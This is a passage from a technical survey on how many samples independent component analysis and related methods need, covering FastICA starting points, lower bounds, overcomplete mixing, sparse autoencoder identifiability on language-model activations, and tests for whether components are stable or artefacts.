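The columns aₖ are the eigenvectors of this matrix. The random factors aₖᵀGaₖ make the eigenvalues differ even when all the kurtoses are equal. After about d² draws of G, we select the draw with the largest leading eigenvalue, which for large d is roughly √2 times the second eigenvalue of the same matrix. The corresponding leading eigenvector is the starting point.

Earlier versions of this idea needed about d³ samples because the estimated table was too inaccurate with fewer. Auddy and Yuan reduce this to about d² with two changes. The table depends partly on the means of the products xᵢxⱼ, which whitening has already fixed, so they insert the exact values instead of estimating them. They also use half of the samples to find the d-dimensional subspace that contains the cumulants, and project the estimate from the other half onto it. With high probability, the starting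 point then lies within about 15 degrees of a column. The full table is still large, with 348 billion entries at d = 768, or 2.8 terabytes in double precision.

From there, ordinary FastICA does the rest. If the current error is η, the sampling error in the next step is at most a constant times

(√(d/n)(1 + η) + (d/√n)η²) / |κ₄|

The table as a whole has an error of order d/√n, but this error is multiplied by η² and shrinks as the estimate improves. After a number of steps proportional to log d, only the error of order √(d/n) remains. Auddy and Yuan show that this rate holds for all the columns, even though the algorithm extracts them one by one, and also when the covariance is unknown, provided that whitening uses separate samples.

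The number of samples required is therefore the larger of d² and d/ε². For 768 sources and ε = 0.1, d² is larger, at about 590,000. For errors below 1/√d, or about 2 degrees for 768 sources, d/ε² is larger, so fast algorithms no longer need extra samples, apart from constant factors.

Simulations with Laplace sources support the improvement. With 90 to 150 sources and 10,000 to 24,000 samples, the new start was more accurate than the earlier version of random slicing. These sample sizes are close to d² and far below d³ (22,500 and 3.4 million for 150 sources). With 25 sources, standard FastICA and JADE packages that extract one source at a time did poorly even with 2,000 samples.

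Auddy and Yuan also apply the method to monthly returns of 30 industry portfolios from July 1972 to September 2022, and report confidence intervals for the columns. The first component is mostly consumer sectors, and the third includes oil, coal and mining. The intervals have little theoretical support, because the theory behind them requires n to be well above (d log d)², which is about 10,000 for d = 30. The data cover only 603 months, which is below even d² = 900. For d = 768, (d log d)² is about 26 million.

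### The cost of near-Gaussian sources

The rates above hide the cost of near-Gaussian sources in their constants, because they assume that |κ₄| stays above some fixed positive value. (A single source with zero kurtosis is harmless, as in Comon's theorem.) Auddy and Yuan's formula for the distribution of the errors makes the cost visible. In any direction perpendicular to column j, the error has variance

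Var(sⱼ³) / (nκ₄(sⱼ)²)

For sources close to Gaussian, this is about 15/(nκ₄²). With 768 sources and κ₄ = 0.3, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 13 million samples instead of 76,800.

For a Laplace source, Auddy and Yuan's formula gives 10/n, compared with 6/n for one-unit FastICA in the earlier table. The values differ because the formula assumes whitening with the true covariance. Whitening with the sample covariance cancels part of the sampling error, much as centring on the sample mean does for skewed sources.

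The starting point is also reliable only if the error in the cumulant table, of order d/√n, is small compared with κ₄. The threshold for n is therefore closer to d²/κ₄² than to d², which means 11 times as many samples when κ₄ = 0.3. Very sparse sources have a large κ₄, but they strain the assumptions because the constants also depend on the eighth moment, which is a million for a source that is active 1% of the time.

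### The search phase

Most users start FastICA from a random vector. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, ask how many samples it then needs to find any trace of a source. They call the period before this the search phase. Their data are Gaussian in every direction except one, v, along which they are a ±1 variable plus Gaussian noise. Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so PCA cannot find v.

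A short calculation with the kurtosis contrast shows why the search is hard. Let α be the overlap between the current vector w and v. One FastICA step produces a signal of size κ₄α³ along v. Averaging over n samples also leaves a random error of about √(15/n) in each of d directions, or √(15d/n) in total. While the noise dominates, the squared overlap after the step is therefore about

κ₄²α⁶n / (15d)

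A random start has α² = 1/d, which gives κ₄²n/(15d⁴). For a single step to find v, n must be of order d⁴.

Ricci and colleagues prove this scaling for smooth contrasts such as log cosh u and −exp(−u²/2). With a constant times d⁴ samples, one step recovers v almost perfectly. With d^(4 − δ) samples, the squared overlap after one step is at most of order 1/d^δ for δ up to 1. With d³ samples or fewer, it stays at order 1/d, no better than the squared overlap of a random vector with v.

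Their theorem covers only the first step, although they summarise it as FastICA requiring at least d⁴ samples. By the formula above, the overlap grows from one step to the next if n exceeds about 15d³/κ₄², so several steps on fresh data could succeed with fewer than d⁴ samples per step. Their simulations also suggest this. With d = 50, FastICA failed with 2,500 samples per step (d²), recovered v slowly and erratically with about 270,000 (d^3.2), and recovered it within a few steps with 6.25 million (d⁴).

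FastICA's second term, −E[g′(wᵀx)]w, is essential in this phase. For Gaussian data, E[x g(wᵀx)] equals E[g′(wᵀx)]w, so the first term mostly reproduces the current vector w. The second term cancels that part and leaves the small non-Gaussian signal. Ricci and colleagues show that with unlimited data one full step finds v, whereas a step without the second term leaves the squared overlap at order 1/d.

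They compare FastICA with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which here updates w after every sample. By an existing theorem, SGD finds v with slightly more than d³ samples. Smoothing the contrast reduces this to about d². The smoothed version replaces the contrast at w with its average over a ring of directions (w + λz)/|w + λz|, where z is a random unit vector perpendicular to w. The contrast is almost flat near a random start, and averaging over a wide ring picks up a slope from further away. The best width is λ = d^(1/4).

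The gain depends on the contrast. With kurtosis, smoothed SGD needs about d² samples, but with log cosh u or −exp(−u²/2) it still needs about d³. Both functions contain a component proportional to u², which adds noise but carries no information in whitened data. Kurtosis is therefore the better choice for the search, even though log cosh gives more accurate final estimates for Laplace sources. The proof for smoothed SGD assumes that the non-Gaussian variable has lighter tails than a Gaussian, so it doesn't cover Laplace sources. The FastICA theorem excludes them too, but simulations of FastICA with a Laplace variable showed the same scaling.

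### Why image patches are easier

Ricci and colleagues also ran FastICA on patches of photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. With n = 2d patches, the contrast on held-out data stayed near its starting value. With n = 2d², it began to change immediately, much sooner than the theory predicts. This change shows that FastICA found a non-Gaussian direction, though not necessarily an independent source.

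They considered several explanations. Their preferred one is that images are strongly non-Gaussian. The fourth moment of a Laplace source is twice that of a Gaussian, and the ratio was even higher along the edge-like filters that ICA finds in images, although the estimates depended on the patch size. They also considered skewness, because image patches have skewed projections, but the usual contrasts are symmetric and cannot use it. FastICA found nothing when they replaced the ±1 variable with one that has a skewness of 1 and no excess kurtosis (0 half of the time, −1 a third of the time and 2 otherwise).

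This fits the formula above, in which the required n is proportional to 1/κ₄². A source with κ₄ = 30 needs a hundredth as many samples as one with κ₄ = 3. The model also has only one non-Gaussian direction, while images have many, so a random start is likely to be closer to one of them. In another experiment, SGD found edge-like filters in 100,000 patches reduced to 600 dimensions, fewer patches than d² = 360,000. The d² and d³ rules can therefore overestimate the sample size needed for strongly non-Gaussian data.

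### Several components learned at once

In practice, ICA estimates many directions together and keeps them perpendicular, so the estimates affect each other. *Learnability and Competition in High-Dimensional Multi-Component ICA* (Genç, Demir and Doğan, 2026) analyses this interaction for SGD when the number of sources is fixed and the dimension d tends to infinity. In that limit, the overlaps between estimates and sources follow ordinary differential equations in which one unit of time corresponds to d samples.

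If each estimate starts with a substantial overlap with a different source, the estimates behave almost independently. With a cubic update rule, the overlap q with a nearly Gaussian source changes at the rate

dq/dt ≈ τ|κ₄|q³(1 − q²) − 7.5τ²q

where τ is the learning rate. The first term is the signal and the second is the effect of noise. Since q²(1 − q²) is never more than 1/4, learning is possible only if τ is below about |κ₄|/30. When sources differ in kurtosis, raising τ therefore makes them unlearnable one after another. Genç and colleagues observed this staircase in simulations with ten sources.

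If two estimates start with similar overlaps with the same source, both move towards it. Only one can converge to it, because the estimates must stay perpendicular, and the other has to move away before it can converge to a different source. In their two-source example, this took thousands of time units, which at d = 768 would mean millions of samples, and it required a smaller learning rate. An estimate that overlaps with two sources moves towards the one with the larger |κ₄|q², so it moves towards a source with four times the other's kurtosis even if its overlap with that source is only just over half as large.

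These results apply only after the search phase, because they assume initial overlaps that do not shrink as d grows, such as 0.3. If we put q² = 1/d into the equation anyway, the signal exceeds the noise only when τ is below about |κ₄|/(7.5d), and escaping from the start then takes on the order of d³/κ₄² samples. This agrees with the d³ rule for SGD, and the κ₄² in the denominator means that near-Gaussian sources require more samples.

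### Sources that match more of the Gaussian's moments

Some non-Gaussian sources match a Gaussian in kurtosis and in many other moments. Let k be the order of the first moment that differs. A skewed source has k = 3, and a symmetric source with non-zero kurtosis has k = 4. The three-valued source that is non-zero a third of the time has k = 6, because its sixth moment is 9 and a Gaussian's is 15.

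In *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues (2024) study data with one hidden non-Gaussian direction and Gaussian noise in all others. Under mild conditions, about d samples contain enough information to find the direction, but the known general methods that need so few search exponentially many directions. A simple, fast method based on the kth moments needs about d^(k/2) samples. For d = 768, this is 21,000 samples for k = 3, 590,000 for k = 4 and 453 million for k = 6. Skewness can therefore make the direction much easier to find, but only for a method whose contrast is not symmetric.

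Several classes of algorithms provably cannot do much better, even at the easier task of distinguishing such data from pure Gaussian noise. In the list below, m is the number of matching moments, so m = k − 1.

- Sum-of-squares algorithms solve a hierarchy of convex optimisation problems. Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues prove that they fail with fewer than d^((1 − ε)k/2) samples, for any small ε, up to a level of the hierarchy that grows roughly like √(log d). The source must also satisfy some conditions on its moments.
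- Low-degree polynomial tests compute a polynomial of the data and compare it with the midpoint between its two expected values. They succeed if these values are far apart relative to the polynomial's spread. The sum-of-squares result also rules them out below about d^(k/2).
- Statistical-query algorithms never see individual samples, only averages of bounded functions with some error. The class covers spectral methods, moment and tensor methods and many local searches. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2024), in *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions*, prove that for even m they need either exponentially many queries or an accuracy of about d^(−m/4), which corresponds to about d^(m/2) samples.
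- Polynomial threshold tests compare a low-degree polynomial with any threshold, even if its expected values are not well separated. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, prove that for even m they fail below about d^(m/4) samples.

The 2025 paper constructs a source for which a threshold test succeeds with about d^(m/4) samples. The lower figure for threshold tests is therefore not just a weakness of the proof, and d^(k/2) is not a barrier for every fast algorithm. For ordinary symmetric sources, m is only 3, so the threshold-test bound is below the d samples that any method needs. This bound doesn't support the d² barrier, which rests on the results for the narrower classes.

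Another exception applies to sources that take only a few exact values. Algorithms based on lattice reduction, which are outside the four classes, search for whole-number relations in the data. They can find the hidden direction with about d samples, however many moments match. They work for the three-valued source above, but fail with the slightest noise.

### Sample sizes and what they permit

The table gives the sample sizes for two activation dimensions typical of small language models. It leaves out all constants, including the factor of 1/κ₄² for sources close to Gaussian.

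| Samples | d = 768 | d = 2,304 | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 768 | 2,304 | A rough estimate, with unlimited computation |
| d² | 590,000 | 5.3 million | FastICA from a computed start, or smoothed SGD with kurtosis |
| d³ | 453 million | 12.2 billion | Plain SGD from a random start |
| d⁴ | 348 billion | 28.2 trillion | Finding a single non-Gaussian direction in one FastICA step from a random start |

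For symmetric sources with moderate kurtosis, this suggests a rough guide:

- With d samples or fewer, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse, so the analyst can't whiten the data without first reducing the dimension.
- Between d and d², the data may contain enough information, but no general fast method can extract it. The highest peaks of the measured kurtosis are probably artefacts, although strongly non-Gaussian sources may still stand out.
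- Between d² and d³, the result depends on the starting point. FastICA can reach an error of order √(d/n) from a good one, but a random start may never leave the search phase.
- Above d³, random starts become workable, and the main concern is the accuracy of the final estimate.

Data from several environments can reduce the required sample size below order d², because covariances alone can identify A when the strengths of the sources differ between environments. *Separation Is a Riesz Energy* (Bi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that d log d samples are enough with about log d environments whose variance patterns clearly differ. For d = 768, that is about 5,100 samples, ignoring constants. The variety of the patterns matters more than the number of environments. Two environments require at least order d² samples, and the requirement scales no better with eight environments if their patterns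 all lie along a line.

The analyst can also reduce d with PCA before running ICA. With a million samples, the d² rule allows up to 1,000 dimensions and the d³ rule only 100. But PCA doesn't reduce the number of sources, so unless the discarded dimensions contain little besides noise, the remaining data mix more sources than there are dimensions.

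## Estimating more sources than dimensions from finite data

When the number of sources, m, exceeds the number of dimensions, d, the mixing matrix A has no inverse, and every linear estimate of a source also contains some of the other sources. These other sources make the estimate look more Gaussian, so finding the columns of A takes more samples.

### How much of a source a projection can keep

Let C = AAᵀ be the covariance of the data, and scale a projection wᵀx to have unit variance. Source k then contributes a share (wᵀaₖ)² of that variance, where aₖ is column k of A. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this share is at most aₖᵀC⁻¹aₖ, which the best linear estimate of the source attains. Over all m sources, these maximum shares sum to the trace of C⁻¹AAᵀ, which equals d, the dimension of the data. The best projection for a source therefore draws, on average, only d/m of its variance from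 that source. With eight times as many sources as dimensions, an average of 7/8 of the variance comes from the other sources, regardless of sample size.

The effect on kurtosis is easiest to compute when the columns of A are random directions of length one. Projecting the data on a true column gives

aₖᵀx = sₖ + Σ (aₖᵀaⱼ)sⱼ, summed over all j other than k

The cosine of the angle between two random directions has a mean square of 1/d. The remainder therefore has a variance of about m/d, and the whole projection about 1 + m/d. The remainder adds much less to the fourth cumulant, because there the cosines enter as fourth powers, which average only about 3/d². If every source has excess kurtosis κ₄, the fourth cumulant of the projection is about κ₄(1 + 3m/d²), which stays close to κ₄ while m is far below d². Dividing by the squared variance gives

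excess kurtosis along a true column ≈ κ₄ / (1 + m/d)²

Gaussian noise of variance m/d on each source would have the same effect.

If a source is active 1% of the time and has Gaussian values when active, those values need a variance of 100 for the source to have a total variance of one. Its fourth moment is then 0.01 × 3 × 100² = 300, and its excess kurtosis is 297. With m = 8d, projecting the data onto the source's own column reduces the excess kurtosis to 297/81, or about 3.7, because the source supplies only 1/9 of the variance. The same projection reduces a Laplace source's excess kurtosis from 3 to 0.04. If the data are whitened first, the source supplies 1/8 of the variance, and the sparse source's excess kurtosis is about 4.6 instead of 3.7.

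### Why a random direction looks nearly Gaussian

A random direction u has a squared cosine of about 1/d with every column, so the projection uᵀx has a variance of about m/d and a fourth cumulant of about 3mκ₄/d². Its excess kurtosis is therefore

3κ₄/m

This is 0.15 for 6,144 of the sparse sources in 768 dimensions. The projection is close to Gaussian by the central limit theorem, because it is a sum of thousands of small independent terms. Even the column closest to u typically has a cosine of only about 0.14 with it, and that column's source accounts for about 0.2% of the projection's variance.

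In this example, the excess kurtosis along a true column is 25 times as large as along a random direction. For m well above d, the ratio is about 1 + d²/(3m), so the true columns become hard to distinguish from random directions as m approaches d². They must also be distinguished from artefacts of the sample, because in whitened data the direction of a single sample has a measured excess kurtosis of about d²/n. The table shows the kurtosis for d = 768 and the sample size at which this artefact shrinks to the level of a true column.

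| Sources | Sparse, true column | Sparse, random direction | Laplace, true column | Samples, sparse | Samples, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2d = 1,536 | 33 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 18,000 | 1.8 million |
| 8d = 6,144 | 3.7 | 0.15 | 0.037 | 161,000 | 16 million |
| 32d = 24,576 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 2.2 million | 214 million |

These are rough thresholds for one kind of artefact, and they don't guarantee that an algorithm will find the columns. But they show that overcomplete ICA is realistic mainly for very sparse sources.

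### The sample bound for Fourier PCA

Goyal, Vempala and Xiao (2014), in *Fourier PCA and Robust Tensor Decomposition*, gave what they believe is the first polynomial-time algorithm for overcomplete ICA with a finite-sample guarantee. It estimates all order-t derivatives of log E[exp(iuᵀx)] at two random points u, where t is an even number such as 4. Because the sources are independent, the derivatives at each point form a matrix BDBᵀ, where D is diagonal and differs between the two points. Column j of B lists all products of t/2 entries of aⱼ, column j of the mixing matrix A. Multiplying one matrix by the inverse of the other gives a matrix whose eigenvectors are the columns of B, and the algorithm recovers a column of A from each.

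The accuracy depends on how far the columns of B are from being linearly dependent, which is measured by B's smallest singular value, σ_min. For t = 4, the columns can be independent for m up to d(d + 1)/2, or 295,296 when d = 768. The earlier example is far below this limit, with 6,144 random directions, and its σ_min is about 0.86 and its largest singular value about 3. But if just two columns of A are 8 degrees apart, σ_min is at most 0.14.

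Accuracy also depends on the gaps between the eigenvalues, because equal eigenvalues leave their eigenvectors undetermined. Cumulants of order t contribute equally at both points, so only higher cumulants can separate the eigenvalues. Goyal and colleagues therefore require each source to have a cumulant of absolute value at least Δ at some order above t and below a limit q. With t = 4, kurtosis does not meet this requirement, and a symmetric source needs a non-zero cumulant of order six or higher. Every non-Gaussian source with finite moments has non-zero cumulants above order t, because Marcinkiewicz proved that only a Gaussian has finitely many non-zero cumulants.

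To estimate the columns with error ε, the theorem asks for

n ≥ (qm(Mₜ + 2) / (τδσ_min))^(cq) × r⁶M₂ₜ / (Δ⁶ε²)

Here Mₜ and M₂ₜ are upper bounds on the sources' moments of order t and 2t, r is the ratio of B's largest singular value to its smallest, and c is an unspecified constant. The failure probability is at most 20m²δ. The scale τ of the two random points must shrink with Δ, δ and σ_min, so the true dependence on all three is much steeper than it looks.

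Only the 1/ε² factor in this bound is mild. For symmetric sources and t = 4, the proof's choices of τ and δ give a power of m above 100 and a power of 1/Δ above 20. With 6,144 sources, m¹⁰⁰ alone is about 10³⁷⁹. The theorem establishes that the required sample size grows polynomially for fixed t and q, but the bound is too large to help in choosing a sample size.

When t is at least 4, Gaussian noise causes no bias, for the same reason that it leaves fourth cumulants unchanged, so the algorithm needs no change. The noise does add sampling error. If the noise satisfies the same moment limits as the sources, the proof's bound on the error in the derivatives at most doubles, and taking four times as many samples offsets this. Stronger noise requires higher moment limits.

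### Typical mixing matrices and the low-dimensional barrier

A bound that depends on σ_min is of little use if σ_min is usually tiny. *The More, the Merrier* (Anderson, Belkin and colleagues, 2013) addresses this with a smoothed analysis, which randomly perturbs a worst-case input. The analysis takes any matrix with d(d − 1)/2 columns and adds independent Gaussian noise of variance v to each entry. For t = 4, the smallest singular value of B then exceeds v/d⁷ with probability at least 1 − C/d, where C is a constant.

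Some mixing matrices still defeat the algorithm, but small random changes to them would almost always fix this. The guaranteed value is still tiny, since d⁷ is about 10²⁰ for d = 768. Randomly chosen columns give a far larger value, such as the 0.86 above, at least when m is only a few times d.

Anderson, Belkin and colleagues use Fourier PCA to find the centres of m Gaussian clouds from samples of their mixture. They draw a number from a Poisson distribution and add up that many samples. The numbers of samples from each cloud are then independent Poisson variables. These counts act as the sources, and the centres act as the columns of A. All cumulants of a Poisson variable equal its mean, so no higher cumulant vanishes and the eigenvalues separate.

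The sample size in the theorem is polynomial in 1/ε, in 1/σ_min and in m raised to the power t², which is 16 for t = 4. It also depends on the size and spacing of the centres and on the ratio of the largest to the smallest cloud. The noise is the spread of the clouds, and its standard deviation also enters to the power t². The method needs to know the noise covariance because it adds extra noise to give every sum the same total noise.

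The same reduction shows that overcomplete ICA can be infeasible in low dimensions. If K² unit vectors are drawn at random, then with high probability two disjoint subsets of them form the columns of two mixing matrices whose noisy data have exponentially close distributions. Any algorithm therefore needs exponentially many samples to tell the matrices apart.

For the related problem of Gaussian clouds with centres in a cube, Anderson, Belkin and colleagues bound the difference by exp(−c(K/log K)^(1/d)), where c is a positive constant. With K = 10,000, the quantity multiplying c is 33 in two dimensions, 2 in ten dimensions and barely more than 1 in 768 dimensions, so the barrier weakens as the dimension grows. The barrier also depends on noise, because without it Poisson sources would place the data on a discrete set of points, and the two matrices would produce different sets.

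### Using sparsity instead of independence

Sparsity offers another way to separate more sources than dimensions. In the example with m = 8d, a source's active values have a standard deviation of 10, while the remainder in its projection has a standard deviation of 2.8. If the analyst knows the column and treats the source as active only when the projection exceeds 11.3, four standard deviations of the remainder, this threshold detects about 28% of the active samples, and about 95% of the samples it flags are active. The d/m limit on linear estimates does not apply because thresholding is non-linear.

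A sparse autoencoder (SAE) applies this idea to neural network activations. Its encoder turns an activation x into a code z with m entries, at most k of them non-zero. Its decoder approximates x by Dz, usually plus a constant vector. D is a learned dictionary whose m columns, called atoms, have length one. Training minimises the reconstruction error |x − Dz|.

SAEs do not assume that the entries of z are independent, so the ICA theorems do not cover them. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask whether two SAEs trained on the same distribution must agree. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if the two dictionaries and the two codes are close after reordering the atoms and changing signs. Researchers can test this on real activations without knowing the true dictionary. Two SAEs that both recover the true features must agree, but two SAEs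 could also agree on the wrong features.

Their theorem requires the following of both SAEs:

- The reconstruction error is at most ε on every input, not just on average.
- For any two inputs, D nearly preserves lengths on the atoms active for either one. If z uses only those atoms, |Dz|² lies between (1 − δ)|z|² and (1 + δ)|z|², with δ below 1.
- For every atom, some two inputs have that atom and no other in common. This fails if two atoms always occur together.
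- The codes that use a given set of k atoms vary in all k directions. The constant ζ measures how much they vary.
- The inputs have a length of at most some constant B.

The third condition takes the place of ICA's independence assumption. Each set of k active atoms spans a flat k-dimensional patch. If two SAEs reconstruct the same varied inputs, their patches must lie close together. When two patches in one SAE share exactly one atom, they meet only along that atom's line. The matching patches in the other SAE must meet along nearly the same line, so the intersection determines the atom.

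Let α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²). The distance between an atom and its counterpart in the other dictionary, after matching signs, is at most

E = 4(1 + 2/α)√k ε / (ζ√(1 − δ))

and the distance between the two codes of any input is at most

2ε/√(1 − δ) + √k E(B + ε)/(1 − δ)

Both bounds are proportional to ε when ε is small. Neither depends on the number of samples, because the theorem applies to SAEs that meet its conditions on the whole distribution.

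After the paper's acceptance, Nelson and colleagues formalised the proof in the proof checker Lean with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and found that the original condition on the variety of codes was too weak. The codes must vary even among inputs that share a set of atoms in the first SAE and also share one in the second. The new condition ensures this by requiring the codes for each set to fill a region of positive volume. Lean confirms the bounds, but the formal proof does not derive the variety of codes from the new condition.

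### How small the error has to be

The theorem applies only if ε is at most

ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2))

Nelson and colleagues used k = 40 and inputs of length one in their experiments. With these values, the limit on ε is below 0.007 even in the most favourable case, because ζ cannot exceed the length of the longest code. Their SAEs had a root-mean-square error of about 0.4 on the language model Pythia-160M, roughly 60 times the limit. Even if the error were at the limit, the theorem would guarantee only that matching atoms are within about 29 degrees of each other.

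The theorem therefore gives conditions that help two SAEs agree, but it does not guarantee that any SAE in the paper will do so. These conditions led to three changes to the standard TopK SAE, which keeps the k largest positive entries. AbsTopK also keeps large negative entries, the iSAE adds a penalty that lowers δ, and the iSAE-ME adds an encoder that refines the code in five steps.

Nelson and colleagues trained each version several times with different random seeds, always with 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions. The synthetic data came from 4,096 random directions. For each code, they drew independent Gaussian values and kept only the 40 largest in absolute value, so each source was active about 1% of the time, as in the earlier example. In the table, similarity is the mean absolute cosine between matched atoms. Overlap is the number of atoms active in both codes divided by the number active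 in either.

| Version | Synthetic: squared error | Similarity | Overlap | Pythia: squared error | Similarity | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On synthetic data, the full set of changes made the SAEs agree almost perfectly. Part of the gain came from the test's design, because the synthetic codes take both signs and TopK needs two atoms for each direction. The step-by-step encoder affected the codes most, which suggests that a single linear map followed by a threshold is too crude even when the dictionary is nearly right.

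On Pythia, by contrast, the version with the lowest reconstruction error agreed least between runs, and even AbsTopK, which agreed most, shared only about 31 of the 40 active atoms. The penalty on δ worked as intended on the dictionary but lowered the overlap of the codes. On DINOv2, a vision model, the penalty raised the overlap from 0.524 to 0.585. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining disagreement comes mostly from the optimisation, though they think the SAEs may also be too small to represent the data.

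Two solutions can have matching dictionaries but different codes. If four atoms lie in one plane, any point in that plane can be written as a combination of the first two atoms or of the last two, with the same number of active entries and the same error. Nelson and colleagues use this to construct a dictionary for which every continuous encoder can be replaced by an equally accurate one with different active atoms. Stability checks often compare only the atoms, which would miss this difference.

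### Recovering a true dictionary

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove a stronger result but assume more. They assume that a true dictionary exists and that every activation combines at most a fixed number of its features, with non-negative coefficients. The number of features may exceed d but grows at most polynomially in d. They also define when such a dictionary is identifiable, because the same data can have several factorisations.

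Chen and colleagues' theorem concerns a training algorithm, whereas the theorem of Nelson and colleagues assumes that training has already succeeded. Each neuron projects the data, adds a bias and applies a non-linear function. The algorithm keeps adjusting the bias so that the neuron is active at a suitable rate. Chen and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers all the features under certain conditions on the data. One step of the proof shows that the neurons' inputs are approximately Gaussian, much like the random projections above. The bias then acts as a threshold that removes most of the Gaussian bulk and leaves the rare large values.

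An improved variant, Group Bias Adaptation, was applied to language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and reportedly learned more consistent features across runs than TopK. This is evidence that the method is stable, but the recovery theorem would apply only if real activations followed the assumed model.

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic about a simpler SAE with no biases and the same weights in the encoder and decoder. They assume independent, non-negative sources, each equal to zero with probability S. If overlapping columns of A form opposite pairs or regular polygons, then Aᵀ is an optimal encoder. The SAE can therefore have exactly the right dictionary but produce wrong codes whenever overlapping sources are active together.

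In one example, three columns point to the corners of a triangle in a plane and the sources are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Part of this loss is unavoidable because the three columns add up to zero. Subtracting 0.3 from every source therefore leaves the data unchanged, and no method can distinguish the true values from 0.4, 0.2 and 0. But a better encoder could find those values, which reconstruct the data exactly. The SAE's simple encoder misses the second source because it subtracts half of each of the other two from it.

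Cui and colleagues prove that the codes become correct as S approaches 1, where almost every sample has at most one active source. If 1% of 6,144 sources are active, each sample has about 61 active sources, which is far from this limit. The proof also requires that no two columns form an angle of less than 90 degrees. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can meet this condition, so the result does not cover a dictionary with 8d atoms. With more than 2d atoms, some columns must overlap positively, and an encoder needs a threshold or several refinement steps to distinguish a weakly active source from interference by the others.

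## Testing whether a fitted solution is stable or an artefact

Two runs of FastICA can agree and both be wrong, and no single check can show that a component is real. A sensible order is to compare the fit with one to pure noise, refit from new starting points and on new samples, and then use more specialised tests for surplus Gaussian sources and for noisy data.

### Comparing the fit with Gaussian data

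The check that takes the least computation is to run the same program on independent standard Gaussian data with the same sample size and dimension as the real data, and record the largest kurtosis it finds. The covariance doesn't need to match because FastICA whitens the data first. If the real data were also Gaussian, their largest kurtosis would exceed those from all 19 simulated datasets only one time in 20, so 19 simulations are enough for a test at the 5% level.

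This comparison is necessary because FastICA chooses its directions after seeing the data. For 10,000 Gaussian samples in ten dimensions, the largest excess kurtosis over all directions is roughly 0.25. In a direction fixed in advance, the standard error is 0.05, so even a value of 0.15 would look significant. With n samples in d dimensions, the maximum scales as √(d/n) when n is much larger than d², and is about d²/n when n is smaller and single samples dominate.

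Särelä and Vigário (2003), in *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA*, warn of two such artefacts. One is the spike-like signals that ICA produces when there are too few samples or a lot of noise. These are the projections described earlier that point straight at a single sample. With 100 channels and 400 samples, such an output jumps to 10 once and is otherwise noise with a standard deviation of 0.87. Its excess kurtosis is about 24, even if the data are purely Gaussian. As n approaches d, the noise disappears and leaves a single spike on a flat line.

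The second artefact is a broad bump. It appears when the signal's power falls with frequency f roughly as 1/f, so that slow fluctuations dominate. Neighbouring samples are then similar, so a projection that is large at one moment is also large just before and after it. Särelä and Vigário demonstrate both artefacts on artificial signals and on magnetoencephalograms, recordings of the brain's magnetic field. They consider bumps the more severe problem and argue that the strict ICA model cannot solve it. They propose making the estimation more robust or modelling more of the data's structure.

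Independent Gaussian samples are too lenient a null for recordings with slow fluctuations, because they contain no such fluctuations and so produce no bumps. A better null can be made by taking the Fourier transform of the recording, keeping the amplitude at each frequency, and shifting each frequency's phase by its own random amount, which is the same in all channels. The result is close to Gaussian and has the same correlations over time as the original.

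A fit that beats the Gaussian null shows only that the data are not Gaussian. The earlier example of two Gaussian variables with a common volatility would pass easily, even though rotating it doesn't change its distribution. A stricter null keeps each whitened sample's distance from the origin but gives it a random direction. This preserves the volatility and removes any preferred axes, so real sources should produce a higher kurtosis than the randomized data. Failing to beat the null doesn't prove that there are no sources. They may be skewed, which a symmetric contrast misses, or the search may have stopped too early.

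### Refitting from new starts and on new samples

To compare two fits, the user applies both unmixing matrices to the same data, computes the absolute correlation between every output of one and every output of the other, and pairs the outputs one to one to maximise the total. For whitened data, these correlations are the cosines of the angles between the directions. The correlations need a baseline, because the best of many random matches can be high by chance. In ten dimensions, the closest of ten random directions typically has a cosine of 0.57 with a given component, compared with 0.12 for the closest of 768 in 768 dimensions.

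ICASSO, a method by Himberg and Hyvärinen, automates the comparison across many runs. It runs FastICA repeatedly from random starts, on resampled data, or both, then pools all the estimated components and clusters them by absolute correlation, merging the most similar groups step by step. A stable component gives a tight cluster with one member from each run. A cluster's quality index is the average similarity among its members minus their average similarity to all other estimates, so it is close to 1 for a compact, isolated cluster. Artoni (2014) combines ICASSO with the bootstrap to assess the reliability of components from EEG, recordings of electrical activity at the scalp.

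The bootstrap draws n samples from the data with replacement, so any given sample appears in about 63% of the new data sets. A spike that depends on one extreme sample can therefore return in most bootstrap fits and form a cluster that looks stable. But it can't return in both halves of a split, because only one half contains the sample. With time series, the halves should consist of long blocks, because assigning neighbouring moments to the halves at random puts parts of the same bump in both. Block halves can also disagree because the mixing matrix changed during the recording, which a comparison with random halves may reveal.

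Meinecke and co-authors developed a resampling test that shows which components the data fail to separate. The test resamples the fitted outputs and reruns ICA on each resample, starting from the existing solution. Each refit differs from that solution by a rotation, which the test breaks down into an angle for every pair of components. It then tabulates the root mean square angle for each pair. A large entry for components k and l means that the data barely fix the angle between them. A block of large entries marks a group of components that the data separate from the rest but not from each other.

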